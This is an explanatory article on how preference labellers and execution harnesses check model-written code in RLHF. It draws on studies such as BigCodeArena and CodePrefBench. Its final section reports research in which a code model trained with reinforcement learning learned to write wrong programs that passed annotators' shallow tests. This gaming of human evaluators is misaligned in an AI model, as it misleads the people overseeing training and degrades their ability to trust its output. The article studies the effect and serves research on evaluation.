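# Checking that model-written code runs and is correct during preference labelling

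## What is being checked when two pieces of code are compared?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. A later stage, called post-training, makes this ability useful in conversation. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called annotators compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Each comparison produces a preference label, which records which of two answers to the same prompt is better, or that they tie. Many prompts ask for computer code, which is hard to compare because an incorrect program can look correct.

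*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic RLHF method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for the answer's quality. Finally, they score many of the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. In both methods, the language model learns to do more of whatever the labels mark as better. A newer method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains directly on an automatic check, such as whether tests pass.

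A small example comes from McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study of models that review code. The request is for a function in Python, a common programming language, that makes a list of n lists. Call this answer A:

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]
```

A contractor then altered the code on purpose to plant a subtle bug. Call the altered version answer B:

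```
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

In Python, `[]` is an empty list. An annotator might have to judge between two answers, where Answer A makes a new empty list n times and Answer B makes one empty list and repeats it.

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that an annotator prefers A:

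P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With these scores the result is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. It depends only on the gap between the scores, so 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is 0.20. If the annotator missed the bug and chose B because it was shorter, the penalty is 1.70, and training pushes B's score up and A's down.

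The formula does not include the annotator's reason for choosing an answer. A standard reward model takes only the text of the prompt and the answer as input, not the program's output. An annotator who runs both functions produces the same kind of record as one who glances at them, and what the first annotator learns from running the code affects the reward model only through which answer they choose.

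Ties lose information too. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public platform where visitors compare code from two anonymous models and vote for the first, the second, "tie" or "both bad". The researchers count "tie" and "both bad" as the same result when they rank the models, so a pair of good programs is treated the same as a pair of broken ones. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) left ties out of their benchmark in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* because they found them inherently ambiguous.

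### Five claims about a program

Someone who says that a piece of code "works" may mean any of five things. The code *parses* if its syntax is valid Python. It *runs* if it finishes on a given input without an error. It *passes the tests* if its results match those in the test suite, a prepared set of inputs and expected results. It *meets the specification* if it does what the task description requires on every input the description covers. It *does what the user wanted* if it serves the purpose behind the request.

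Each of these can hold while the next one fails, as small changes to `n_lists` show. The test suite in the table has one test, which checks that `n_lists(3)` equals `[[], [], []]`.

| Body of the function | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| `return [[] for _ in range(n)` | Nothing yet | A bracket is missing, and Python reports a syntax error before it runs a line |
| `return [[] for _ in range(m)]` | It parses | The call `n_lists(3)` stops with an error, because `m` does not exist |
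| `return [] * n` | It parses and runs | The result is `[]`, one empty list with nothing in it, and the test fails |
| `return [[]] * n` | It parses, runs and passes the test | The three entries are one and the same list |
| `return [[] for _ in range(n)]` | It parses, runs, passes and gives n separate lists | The user may have wanted to split an existing list into n parts |

Zhuo and colleagues built their platform because model-written code so often falls in the middle of this range. It looks like valid code but fails when it runs or does a different task. The illustration in McAleese and colleagues contains a second case, a function below `n_lists` called `reverse_list` that returns `input_list[:-1:]`. It runs without error, but for the input `[1, 2, 3]` it returns `[1, 2]`, because that expression drops the last item and keeps the order. (The expression that reverses a list is `[::-1]`.)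 The reviewer's note beside the code is only about `n_lists`.

Answer B needs a closer look, because it gets furthest before it fails. This is what a programmer sees who loads it and types in a few lines (Python's prompt is `>>>`):

```
>>> lists = n_lists(3)
>>> lists
[[], [], []]
>>> lists == [[], [], []]
True
>>> lists[0].append(3)
>>> lists
[[3], [3], [3]]
```

The programmer added the number 3 to the first list, and it appeared in all of them. The last line would read `[[3], [], []]` with answer A.

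The reason is that the star repeats references to the same items instead of copying them (D'Aprano, 2021, *Shallow copy occurs when list multiplication is used to create nested lists*). Answer B therefore returns three references to a single list. The equality test cannot reveal this, because Python counts two lists as equal when the values at each position are equal (Execute Program, *Identity and Equality*). Python's `is` operator checks whether two names refer to the same object. The line `lists[0] is lists[1]` gives True for answer B and False for answer A, so a one-line test would have caught the bug.

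D'Aprano was replying to a user who had reported this behaviour as a fault in Python, and he closed the report as "not a bug". Python's official documentation covers the case with nearly the same session as above and a remark that it often confuses newcomers. The language is therefore working as intended and will never raise an error here. `[[]] * n` is a mistake only if the request was for n separate lists.

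Even that relation has exceptions. The request does not include the word "separate", though nearly every programmer would assume the lists should be. Some users would never notice the difference, because if the rest of their program only replaces whole entries, with lines such as `lists[0] = [3]`, answer B gives `[[3], [], []]`, just as answer A does. The five claims therefore do not form a strict hierarchy. A program can break the specification and still serve the user, and a program that meets the specification can fail a badly written test.

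### False positives and false negatives

A check on code can give a false positive, where it accepts wrong code, or a false negative, where it rejects correct code. The equality test gives a false positive when it accepts answer B. A false negative could arise because the request doesn't name the function. A tester might well have written a test that calls `make_lists(3)`, and answer A would then fail with a missing-name error even though it is correct.

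Writers on software testing often use the two terms the other way round, because they treat a reported failure as the "positive" result. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), for instance, a false positive is a test that should have passed but that the check reports as failed. Anyone comparing error rates across the two literatures has to check the definitions first.

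Whether a check's result is wrong also depends on which of the five claims it is used to support. A check that only detects crashes is right to pass `return [] * n`, because the code runs, but the result is badly wrong if someone takes it to mean that the code meets the specification.

When two answers are compared, the errors combine. If the equality test accepts both A and B, it gives no reason to choose between them, and the label will depend on something else, perhaps B's shorter length. If the test also rejects A because of its name, while B happens to have the name the tester expected, the test result will support a label that favours the wrong answer.

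### Where the right answer comes from

More tests reduce the false positives but can't rule them out. Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. If a function accepts infinitely many inputs, someone can write an incorrect program that passes any finite set of tests by storing the expected results for the tested inputs and returning nonsense for all others.

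Dijkstra knew that his remark had exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, notes that trying every possible input can prove a function correct if the number of inputs is finite, and that tests show whether a function works for the inputs they cover. For example, a programmer who has tried a calendar function on every date within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million dates, has shown that it works for those dates, provided that she knew the right result for each.

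But running the equality test on more inputs would not reveal the bug in answer B, because B would pass for every n up to a million. The bug appears only after someone modifies one of the lists, which the equality test doesn't do. A test that appends to the first list and then looks at the others can catch it, but only when n is at least 2, because with a single list there is nothing else to change. The tester therefore has to choose both a suitable input and the right property to check.

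The programmer's proviso that she knew the right result for each date leaves out the harder problem of finding those results. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up. For example, a function that checks for leap years correctly returns false for 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but whoever wrote the test had to know that rule. For most real programs, nobody knows the right results in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

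Mughal and Bilal distinguish seven sources from which a verdict can draw its authority, and with `n_lists` it is easy to see how much depends on the choice:

- A written specification would settle the matter if it contained the word "separate".
- The present behaviour of the code is no help, because a tester who records what answer B does and expects the same next time has written the bug into the test.
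- An earlier version of the program works as a standard only if it was right.
- A crash is evidence that needs no specification, but B never crashes.
- A second, independent implementation would disagree with B after the append.
- A person can simply state what the result should be.
- A language model can supply an expected result from its training alone, with no document behind it that anyone could inspect.

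The review presents its view of which sources deserve more trust as a conceptual argument, not a measurement. In practice, a defective specification may be worth less than a well-tested reference program. Just over half of the 83 studies reviewed, all on oracles that involve language models, reach a verdict without a specification.

Every preference pair contains a second implementation, so an annotator can run A and B on the same calls and compare the results. After the append, one gives `[[3], [], []]` and the other `[[3], [3], [3]]`, so at most one of them does what the request requires. The disagreement helps the annotator find where to look, but it doesn't show which answer to prefer. Agreement is even weaker evidence when both answers come from the same model, because the model may have made the same mistake twice. Mughal and Bilal rank agreement among programs from one model as the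 least independent kind of reference.

According to Liu and colleagues, developers now estimate which of two programs is better by running the code, asking people, or asking a model. Code may need particular hardware or exact versions of other software to run, people need experience and time, and model judges have their own biases. All three methods still need an oracle. A test run compares outputs with results that someone or something had to supply, and a person or model reading the code has to rely on some standard for what it should do.

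There is not always a single right view of what a program should do. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls the usual assumption that each program has one true oracle unreasonable, because engineers or users may disagree about what behaviour is correct. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a test suite should distinguish between plausible but incompatible readings of a requirement. Where the requirement leaves the point open, a method could ask a human and should not treat agreement among models as the truth. For example, "a list of n lists" could mean n empty lists or an existing list split into n parts. A BigCodeArena visitor who typed the prompt knows which was meant, but a contractor labelling someone else's prompt has to guess.

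## How is code taken out of an answer and run, and does seeing it run change the judgement?

The most direct way to check whether an answer's code runs is to have annotators run it on their own computers. Snorkel AI, a data-labelling company, started this way. In *Snorkel AI*, Krishnamurthi, one of the company's engineers, describes three problems that followed. The company could not tell which reviewers had run the code and which had only read it. Programs that worked for one reviewer failed for another who had a different version of Python or lacked a library. Reviewers were also running unknown programs on personal machines, where a malicious script could delete files or steal data. The account gives no figures, and it appeared on the blog of Judge0, whose code-running service Snorkel AI then adopted, but all three problems follow from having reviewers run code on their own computers.

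The usual way to remove differences between reviewers' computers is to use a harness, software that takes the code out of an answer, runs it in a controlled environment and records the result. A harness also creates new ways for correct code to fail, because each step assumes things about what the code needs.

### From an answer to a result

The harness first has to find the code. Assistants normally put code in a block that begins with the name of the language, and BigCodeArena, the voting platform that Zhuo and colleagues built, uses that name to choose how to run the block. This fails when an answer splits one program across two blocks, which a human reader would easily join. The platform therefore instructs its models to put everything in a single block and to write programs that need no typed input. If a block has no language name, the harness has to infer the language. The tool in *Multi-Programming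 Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) does this with fixed rules and a neural network. Short snippets are risky because they can be valid in several languages, as `print("hello")` is in Python, Ruby and Lua, and a crash caused by choosing the wrong language is not the model's error.

The harness then needs to install the code's dependencies, the outside packages it uses. BigCodeArena's harness reads the import lines and installs the packages they mention. However, import names and package names don't always match. The line `import cv2` needs a package called `opencv-python`, so a harness that installs packages by their import names would reject correct code. Correct code can also fail because of package versions. BigCodeArena's general-purpose Python environment comes with version 1.26 of numpy, a library for numerical work, so a program that calls `np.concat`, which was added in version 2.0,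 will crash there. When versions conflict, the sandbox in *FullStack Bench* (2024) favours the newer and more popular one and offers a separate environment for old packages. That is a sensible default, but it disadvantages answers to people who asked for help with old projects.

Whether a missing package is the model's fault depends on what the prompt asked for. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) tested coding agents that were told to supply projects with complete lists of their dependencies. Only 68.3% of the projects ran on a clean system without manual repairs. Because the prompts explicitly requested the full list, any missing package was the model's fault. BigCodeArena's harness installs whatever the code imports, so it would have silently repaired some of these omissions. The same answer can count as broken in one harness and working in another.

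The harness then builds the environment. For a page written in React, a library for web interfaces, BigCodeArena replaces one file in a ready-made project, compiles the project and serves the page to the voter's browser. Installing packages requires an internet connection, but untrusted code is safer without one. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a system that runs millions of code files and splits the work into two stages. During set-up the sandbox can reach only a list of trusted package registries, and afterwards the code runs in complete isolation. A well-written program that fetches today's exchange rates will therefore fail in the second stage. The first stage can also fail, because registries limit how many requests they accept. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a model developer's account of its coding models, the developer had to patch some benchmark tasks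 for this reason.

The code runs in a sandbox, commonly a container or a very small virtual machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the harness creates containers from a stored image and destroys them after use, while small virtual machines such as those of E2B, the service behind BigCodeArena, start in under 200 milliseconds. *MuninAI* (2026) points out that the sandbox has to be active from the first import, because importing a Python module runs the module's code.

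The sandbox in *ExecuGraph* (2026) stops a program after five seconds by default and blocks it from writing to files or using modules that reach the operating system, start other programs or open network connections. These limits protect against malicious code and endless loops, but they also stop correct programs, such as a script that renames files or a search that needs eight seconds.

Memory limits are harder to notice. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports running the same model on the same tasks under six settings for memory and processor limits. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where a model works by typing commands on a computer. In the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, compared with 0.5% without a cap. Tripling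 the allowance cut these errors to 2.1% but didn't clearly change the success rate, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory let the model succeed with methods that needed it, and the success rate rose to 6 percentage points above that of the strictest setting.

A single answer in a preference comparison usually needs fewer resources to run than a Terminal-Bench task, so such errors are probably rarer in preference comparisons. But if one answer loads a large data library and the other does the arithmetic without one, the memory limit can still determine which appears to work.

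After the run, the harness collects the program's printed output, error messages, return code and sometimes an image. BigCodeArena instructs models that write command-line programs to include example test cases and print the results, so each model chooses the tests that voters see for its own code. If both versions of `n_lists` ended with `print(n_lists(3))`, a voter who looked only at the output would see no difference between them. The platform lets voters edit the code, so one who suspected a bug could add a more revealing test. Screenshots have a similar weakness. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the model judges in their benchmarks see only the initial screen, which for a game may be little more than a start button.

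Finally, the harness classifies the result. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes a pipeline that records infrastructure errors separately from passes and failures, so that nobody counts a broken container as broken code. The system in *MuninAI* runs Python, only compiles C++, and only checks the syntax and style of R. It therefore labels each result "executed", "compiled" or "linted", because someone who receives unlabelled R code might assume that it had run.

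In AutoCodeArena, an automatic benchmark in which a model judge compares programs, Zhuo and colleagues instead instruct the judge to ignore failures caused by the environment. To do that, the judge has to work out from the code whether it would have succeeded elsewhere. Running the code was supposed to make this unnecessary.

Even a harness that works perfectly can give different results on different days. A fresh sandbox only removes traces of earlier runs, though Zhuo and colleagues write that fresh sandboxes make their results deterministic. One of their examples simulates particles that wander at random until they stick together, and it will draw a different cluster each time unless someone fixes the random seed. Anthropic noticed, without measuring it, that success rates also changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers. The Laguna developers run each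 benchmark four times and report the average, which a voter who runs each program once cannot do.

### What often cannot be run

Some code defeats a harness regardless of its quality:

- **Fragments.** A completion in the middle of an unfinished file is not a program. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that showed developers two such completions side by side in their own editors and gathered 11,604 votes from 1,642 users. It did not execute the completions for them.
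- **Code for private services.** A program that reads a company's database needs a password that no harness should have. *RepoST* (2025) offers a partial solution, in which a language model writes a stand-in for the outside service. A successful run then shows that the code works with the stand-in, and the real service may behave differently.
- **Code for special hardware.** Programs for graphics processors need one in the sandbox. The *FullStack Bench* sandbox supports them, but a harness on ordinary servers can at best compile the code.
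- **Changes to a large codebase.** The whole project has to be installed before anyone can try a ten-line change. The pipeline in *Before They Can Solve* uses prepared containers that the makers of a benchmark published for each task. An ordinary user's project has no such container. The method in *RepoST* avoids the installation by copying one function and the code it depends on into a separate script, which also means that the rest of the project goes untested.

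BigCodeArena avoids most of these cases by instructing the models not to use multiple files, web addresses that need an access key, or most libraries for desktop windows. Even permitted programs may need changes to run in the browser. A PyGame program, for example, has to hand control back to the browser on every frame, which an ordinary desktop game doesn't do. The platform's votes are therefore mostly about small, self-contained programs, and may be a poor guide to preferences about repairs to existing software.

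### BigCodeArena and other platforms that run code for voters

The BigCodeArena study, published in October 2025, is the most detailed public account of preference voting on running code. The platform opened in February 2025 with ten models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and supports 10 programming languages and 8 execution environments. Over five months it collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses. Visitors were unpaid but could use the models for free. The organisers also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience to add more varied prompts. Nine of them had three to five years of Python experience, but only four reported at least a year of JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages used for most web interfaces.

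The platform shows a visitor the two answers only after both models have finished writing and both programs have finished running. Zhuo and colleagues introduced this rule because people may favour whichever answer appears first. The rule also hides differences in the programs' speed, which users might reasonably care about. Once the answers appear, visitors can click through the applications, edit the code and vote.

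For their analysis, the researchers discarded conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code had run. That left 4,731 votes, equal to about a third of all conversations. Web design accounts for 36.1% of them, general problem solving for 22.8% and games for 16.0%. Scientific computing, creative coding and diagrams make up the rest.

The platform also logged what visitors did with the interactive programs. Of 5,557 recorded sessions, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In one example, a visitor who had asked for an event planner picked a date, entered a time and a video link, typed a placeholder name and checked that the form accepted it all. Half a minute is long enough to see that a page loads and a button responds, but rarely long enough to find out what happens when two events overlap.

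Other platforms also let people use the programs before they vote. On WebDev Arena, visitors describe a web application, try the two versions that the models build, and choose the better one. Arena reports more than 80,000 votes since the launch in December 2024. Its successor, Code Arena, followed in November 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), Code Arena shows applications as the models build them, and its leaderboard started without the old votes so that all results would come from the same conditions. By 16 December 2025, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* listed 66,698 votes on 31 models.

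According to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, Code Arena logs every file that a model creates or edits and stores each vote with the model version, the delay and the environment. These records partly address Krishnamurthi's complaint about missing proof, because they show that the application ran. They could also help an analyst exclude votes in which the platform itself had failed, but they can't show how carefully the voter looked.

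### Model judges with and without the results

Zhuo and colleagues used their votes to test whether seeing the results of running code helps model judges, which are language models that compare answers. In this benchmark, BigCodeReward, each judge saw the request and both programs and chose A, B or a tie, once from the code alone and once with the printed output, error messages and screenshots added. The score is how often the judge agreed with the human vote.

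Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with people more often when they had the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o improved most, from 54.6% to 63.8%. The highest score was 66.2%, for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 58.7% from the code alone. Agreement fell for the other two judges, from 57.3% to 46.8% for InternVL3-78B, another open model that accepts images, and from 55.9% to 48.0% for the smaller InternVL3-38B.

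The published scores by topic help explain the pattern. The table gives the change in these scores, in percentage points, after the judge received the execution results. The second column is a simple average over the 13 judges that improved overall.

| Topic | Average of the 13 judges that improved | InternVL3-78B | InternVL3-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | +13.7 | −10.5 | −14.5 |
| Scientific computing | +6.9 | −8.2 | −0.9 |
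| Problem solving | +6.8 | +3.8 | +4.9 |
| Games | +5.4 | −13.0 | −13.2 |
| Web design | +3.4 | −17.1 | −13.2 |
| Creative coding | +2.9 | −20.5 | −19.1 |
| All | +5.3 | −10.5 | −7.9 |

Both InternVL3 models improved on problem solving, where the output is more often plain text, and did much worse on web pages, games and visual art. The most likely explanation is that they handled the screenshots badly, not that information about the run was useless to them. Zhuo and colleagues similarly attribute the drops to trouble combining text and images.

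They are less convincing when they write that the gains were largest for diagrams and games and smaller for problem solving. Their figures support the claim about diagrams, where a judge with only the code has to imagine the picture, although this topic has only about 150 votes. But the average gain was larger for problem solving than for games, and GPT-4o gained 13.7 points on problem solving and 8.1 on games.

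The test is also limited as evidence about execution, because the human voters had seen the programs run. A judge given the same evidence should agree with them more often, whether or not their votes were right. If voters preferred a colourful page with a broken form, a judge shown a screenshot of that page would score well for making the same mistake. The result is good evidence that a judge should see what the voters saw, but weaker evidence that seeing code run makes judgements more accurate.

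### Do people judge better when they see the code run?

BigCodeArena's title promises "more reliable human preferences" through execution. This is plausible, because few people can read two long web pages as code and picture which one looks better, and Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misjudged programs they had not run. But no published study appears to have tested the claim directly. Researchers would have to give the same pairs of answers to two groups, let only one group see the programs run, and compare both sets of votes with an independent standard.

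The BigCodeArena data can't show whether seeing code run changes people's judgement, because the researchers kept only votes from conversations in which code had run. Comparing these with the discarded votes would not answer the question either, since people who don't run the code may differ in patience, skill or the kind of request they make.

To check the quality of its votes, the study had two programmers with more than five years of experience rejudge 470 of the conversations without knowing the original votes. They agreed with the visitors in 80.4% and 86.0% of cases, and with each other in 83.2%. Those rates are high for a task that leaves this much room for taste. But both experts were required to run all the code, with up to ten minutes for each comparison, so the study had no comparison group that judged without seeing the results. A second pair of experts who judged with the results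 hidden would have provided one. Agreement also shows only that the votes are repeatable. Two people who both run `n_lists(3)` and see the same three empty lists will agree and both miss the bug.

The leaderboards allow an indirect comparison. Zhuo and colleagues calculated how closely BigCodeArena's ranking of models matched several others, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The match was 0.68 with coding votes on Chatbot Arena, where people see only the text of the answers, and 0.50 with WebDev Arena, where voters use the running applications. This is the opposite of what one would expect if seeing the code run mattered most. The difference probably has more to do with subject matter, because WebDev Arena covers only web applications, and the match with it rose to 0.68 when the researchers counted only BigCodeArena's plain web pages. With at most ten models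 in each comparison, a few changes in rank would alter these numbers considerably.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) re-analysed the same 4,731 conversations and found that 27 of 66 pairs of models, or 41%, were nearly tied in the votes, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena. Ten models form only 45 pairs, so the study must have counted in some other way, and the percentage is best treated as approximate. The study attributes the near-ties to people also caring about readability, efficiency and design, which a run does not fully reveal. Execution therefore doesn't produce clear winners by itself. The near-ties are not evidence that the votes are unreliable, because two models of similar ability should come out nearly level however carefully people judge them.

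Experiments with programmers come closer to the question, although their participants were choosing code to use, not labelling pairs. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues gave 17 people sets of five model-written suggestions. Eight used an editor that displayed the value of every variable as they worked, and nine had an ordinary Run button. All six failures to judge the suggestions correctly occurred in the group with the Run button, three in each of two tasks, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.206 for each task).

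One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string and settle ties alphabetically. None of the five suggestions did this correctly, and three people accepted a wrong one. One of the three people never ran the code. The other two ran a single suggestion on the example provided and didn't notice that the example contained a tie. One of these two also relied on a comment in the code that incorrectly described ties as settled alphabetically. In the other task, three people ran out of time before reaching a verdict. Two of them had trouble keeping track of which suggestion produced which result, or saw the output of only one suggestion.

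Running the code therefore helped little without an input that exposed the bug and an easy way to compare results. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) is consistent with this. It describes an assistant that proposes test cases and asks the programmer whether the code should pass them. People who used it were significantly more likely to evaluate model-written code correctly. Two participants who wrote their own tests failed to find one that exposed the bug, whereas everyone who saw one well-chosen test from the assistant gave the right verdict on it.

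## How well do people judge whether code is correct?

To measure how often annotators judge code correctly, researchers need programs whose correctness they already know. They commonly take programming exercises with large test suites, hide the tests from the annotators, and compare each verdict with the result of the full suite. Two detailed studies from 2024 used this method. Liu and colleagues had software developers choose the better of two programs, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had students judge programs one at a time.

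### What annotators do with a program

For the part of their benchmark that records general preferences, Liu and colleagues used the same rule as Chatbot Arena, telling developers to pick the answer they would use for the request, or skip the pair if the two were tied. Each developer therefore had to decide whether to run the code and how much a rare bug should count against an otherwise clearer program. Zhuo and colleagues, however, required the experts who rechecked BigCodeArena's votes to run everything.

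Wen and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a single program was correct. Annotators saw a problem and one program, and had ten minutes to decide. They could run the program on their own inputs. They chose one of five answers, ranging from "wrong" with full confidence, through "unsure", to "correct" with full confidence.

Finding people who could do this took some effort. The researchers hired 20 annotators, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, all with Python experience, and gave each of them ten practice programs. Only ten stayed for the main study. The researchers removed people who seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's answers, and people who typed test inputs in the wrong format and then marked the program as wrong. This formatting mistake produces a false negative, just as a harness does when it installs the wrong version of a package. The interface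 also blocked copying to prevent annotators from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Without such a trial, a labelling project would probably keep many annotators like the ones removed here.

The annotators' tests and written reasons show that they often began by scanning for lines that looked likely to fail on unusual inputs, such as one that reads past the end of a list. If they found nothing, they relied more on tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple, without large numbers or long strings.

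One of the study's problems is useful for seeing how a wrong program can survive this. A cinema sells tickets for 25 roubles to a queue of people who each hold a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The clerk starts with no money, and the program has to work out whether the clerk can give everyone the right change in order. Here is an invented solution that is wrong:

```
def can_sell(queue):
    cash = 0
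    for note in queue:
        if note - 25 > cash:
            return "NO"
        cash += 25
    return "YES"
```

An annotator might try the queues 25, 25, 50 (the answer should be YES), 25, 100 (NO) and 50, 25 (NO). The program gets all three right. It fails on 25, 50, 50, where the clerk gives the only 25-rouble note to the second customer and has only a 50 left for the third. The answer should be NO, but the program returns YES because it tracks the total amount of money the clerk has, not which notes. Someone who reads the code carefully can spot this bug without running it. Reading can therefore make up for weak tests, but only if the code is clear enough to follow.

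The time people spend also varies widely, so accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to accuracy in another. Most sessions on BigCodeArena lasted half a minute or less, the annotators in the two 2024 studies took about seven to nine minutes, and OpenAI's contractors took about fifty minutes for each review.

### Choosing the better of two programs

Liu and colleagues recruited 18 developers for their benchmark, CodePrefBench. Two-thirds had degrees in computer science, 95% had more than two years of programming experience, and 43% rated their own Python as advanced. Three developers labelled each pair, and the majority label was used. Each label took 7.8 minutes on average, so each pair took 23.4 minutes of work. The slowest 1% of labels took more than 26 minutes.

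The benchmark has 1,219 pairs with a known answer, in three groups:

- **Correctness (660 pairs).** One program is a solution written by a person, and the other is a model's program that failed a large test suite.
- **Efficiency (352 pairs).** Both programs are correct, but one needs fewer processor instructions on a demanding input.
- **Security (207 pairs).** One program has a weakness that an automatic code scanner detected. The other is a version that GPT-4o repaired and the scanner then accepted.

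The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. The security score is easy to misread. The developers rated 73.9% of the security pairs as equally secure, and the scoring method gives half credit for a tie, so someone who called every pair a tie would score 50%. Liu and colleagues published how much of each score came from half credits, which makes it possible to work backwards to what the developers chose:

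| Pairs | Published score | Chose the better program | Tied or undecided | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

The developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program. When they did pick one program as more secure, they were right about 87% of the time, compared with 93% for correctness and 78% for efficiency. Their main problem with security was failing to notice a difference.

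If a training team discards ties, a wrong choice does more harm than a missed difference, because it pushes the model towards the worse program instead of only losing a label. The developers chose wrongly most often on efficiency, where they labelled one pair in five the wrong way round, although efficiency's published score is 15 points higher than security's.

It also makes the developers' confidence less puzzling. They reported very high confidence for 31.8% of correctness labels, 19.2% of security labels and 11.3% of efficiency labels, and high confidence for the rest. Liu and colleagues were surprised that the developers were more confident about security than about efficiency but judged it less accurately. But among the pairs where the developers picked one program as better, accuracy followed the same order as confidence. Their confidence was misplaced mainly in the ties, where they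 felt sure that a vulnerable program was as safe as its repaired version. In their notes, some developers wrote that they could check correctness by trying the programs, whereas efficiency and security required specialist knowledge.

Some of the errors are simple oversights. One task was to split a string at spaces or commas and, in some cases, count certain lower-case letters. All three developers missed the words "lower-case". In another pair, one program was wrong only when the input was zero, and the developers couldn't tell the two apart. In a security pair, both programs passed a process number to a system command, and both would appear to work with an ordinary number. The unsafe program used a shell, which would also execute any command an attacker had hidden in the number. All three developers preferred the unsafe program.

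The developers consistently chose the correct program on a task whose bug sounds harder to find. The task was to add letters to the end of a string to make the shortest possible palindrome, and the programs searched in different directions for the part that was already a palindrome. A single ordinary input can expose this bug. For example, searching from the wrong end turns `cata` into `catatac` instead of `catac`. People who try a few inputs will find faults that appear on most inputs, however subtle the code looks, but they will miss a fault that appears only at zero.

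Taking the majority of three verdicts corrects one person's slip, but it doesn't help when all three overlook the same word in the task. The score of 84.9% may be higher than annotators would reach in ordinary preference labelling. The exercises are short, and every correctness pair contains exactly one correct program, whereas two answers from the same model are often both right or both wrong. People wrote all the correct programs and models wrote all the wrong ones, so annotators could have used differences in style to tell which was correct.

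People agree less when there is no known answer. Liu and colleagues also took 309 harder tasks, had a model write eight solutions to each, and gave three developers the two solutions whose text differed most. The researchers kept only 145 pairs for the benchmark, those on which the developers' preferences didn't conflict. The other 164 presumably ended in ties or disagreements. Conflicting preferences are not necessarily mistakes, since the researchers found that the two programs sometimes had different strengths and weaknesses.

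### When a model learns to pass the annotators' tests

CodePrefBench measures how people judge a fixed set of programs. In RLHF, the programs change because the model learns to write what annotators approve of. Wen and colleagues tested how this affects the annotators' accuracy.

They used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, and APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests per problem. They counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem. They trained the model first to imitate the reference solutions, then with reinforcement learning.

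RLHF normally uses a reward model trained on human verdicts, but the researchers had too few verdicts on code to train one. Instead, they based the reward on what they had seen in their pilot study. A program received the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, defined as the two tests that most often passed when run on the model's earlier programs. This rule imitates an annotator who tries two easy inputs and accepts the program if both work.

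The rule imitated the annotators well, as its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, where 1 would be a perfect match. The annotators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the results of the full test suites, which suggests that the annotators tended to make the same mistakes. High agreement between annotators, like that on BigCodeArena, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

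The ten annotators then judged programs for 250 problems. The model wrote some of the programs before the reinforcement learning and some after it. The annotators didn't know which version had written a program, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that annotators accepted (false positives) | 29.6% | 47.9% |
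| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The false positive rates cover only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so neither version had easier problems in the comparison. The share of programs that annotators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. Annotators' error rate rose by almost exactly as much as their approval rate, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

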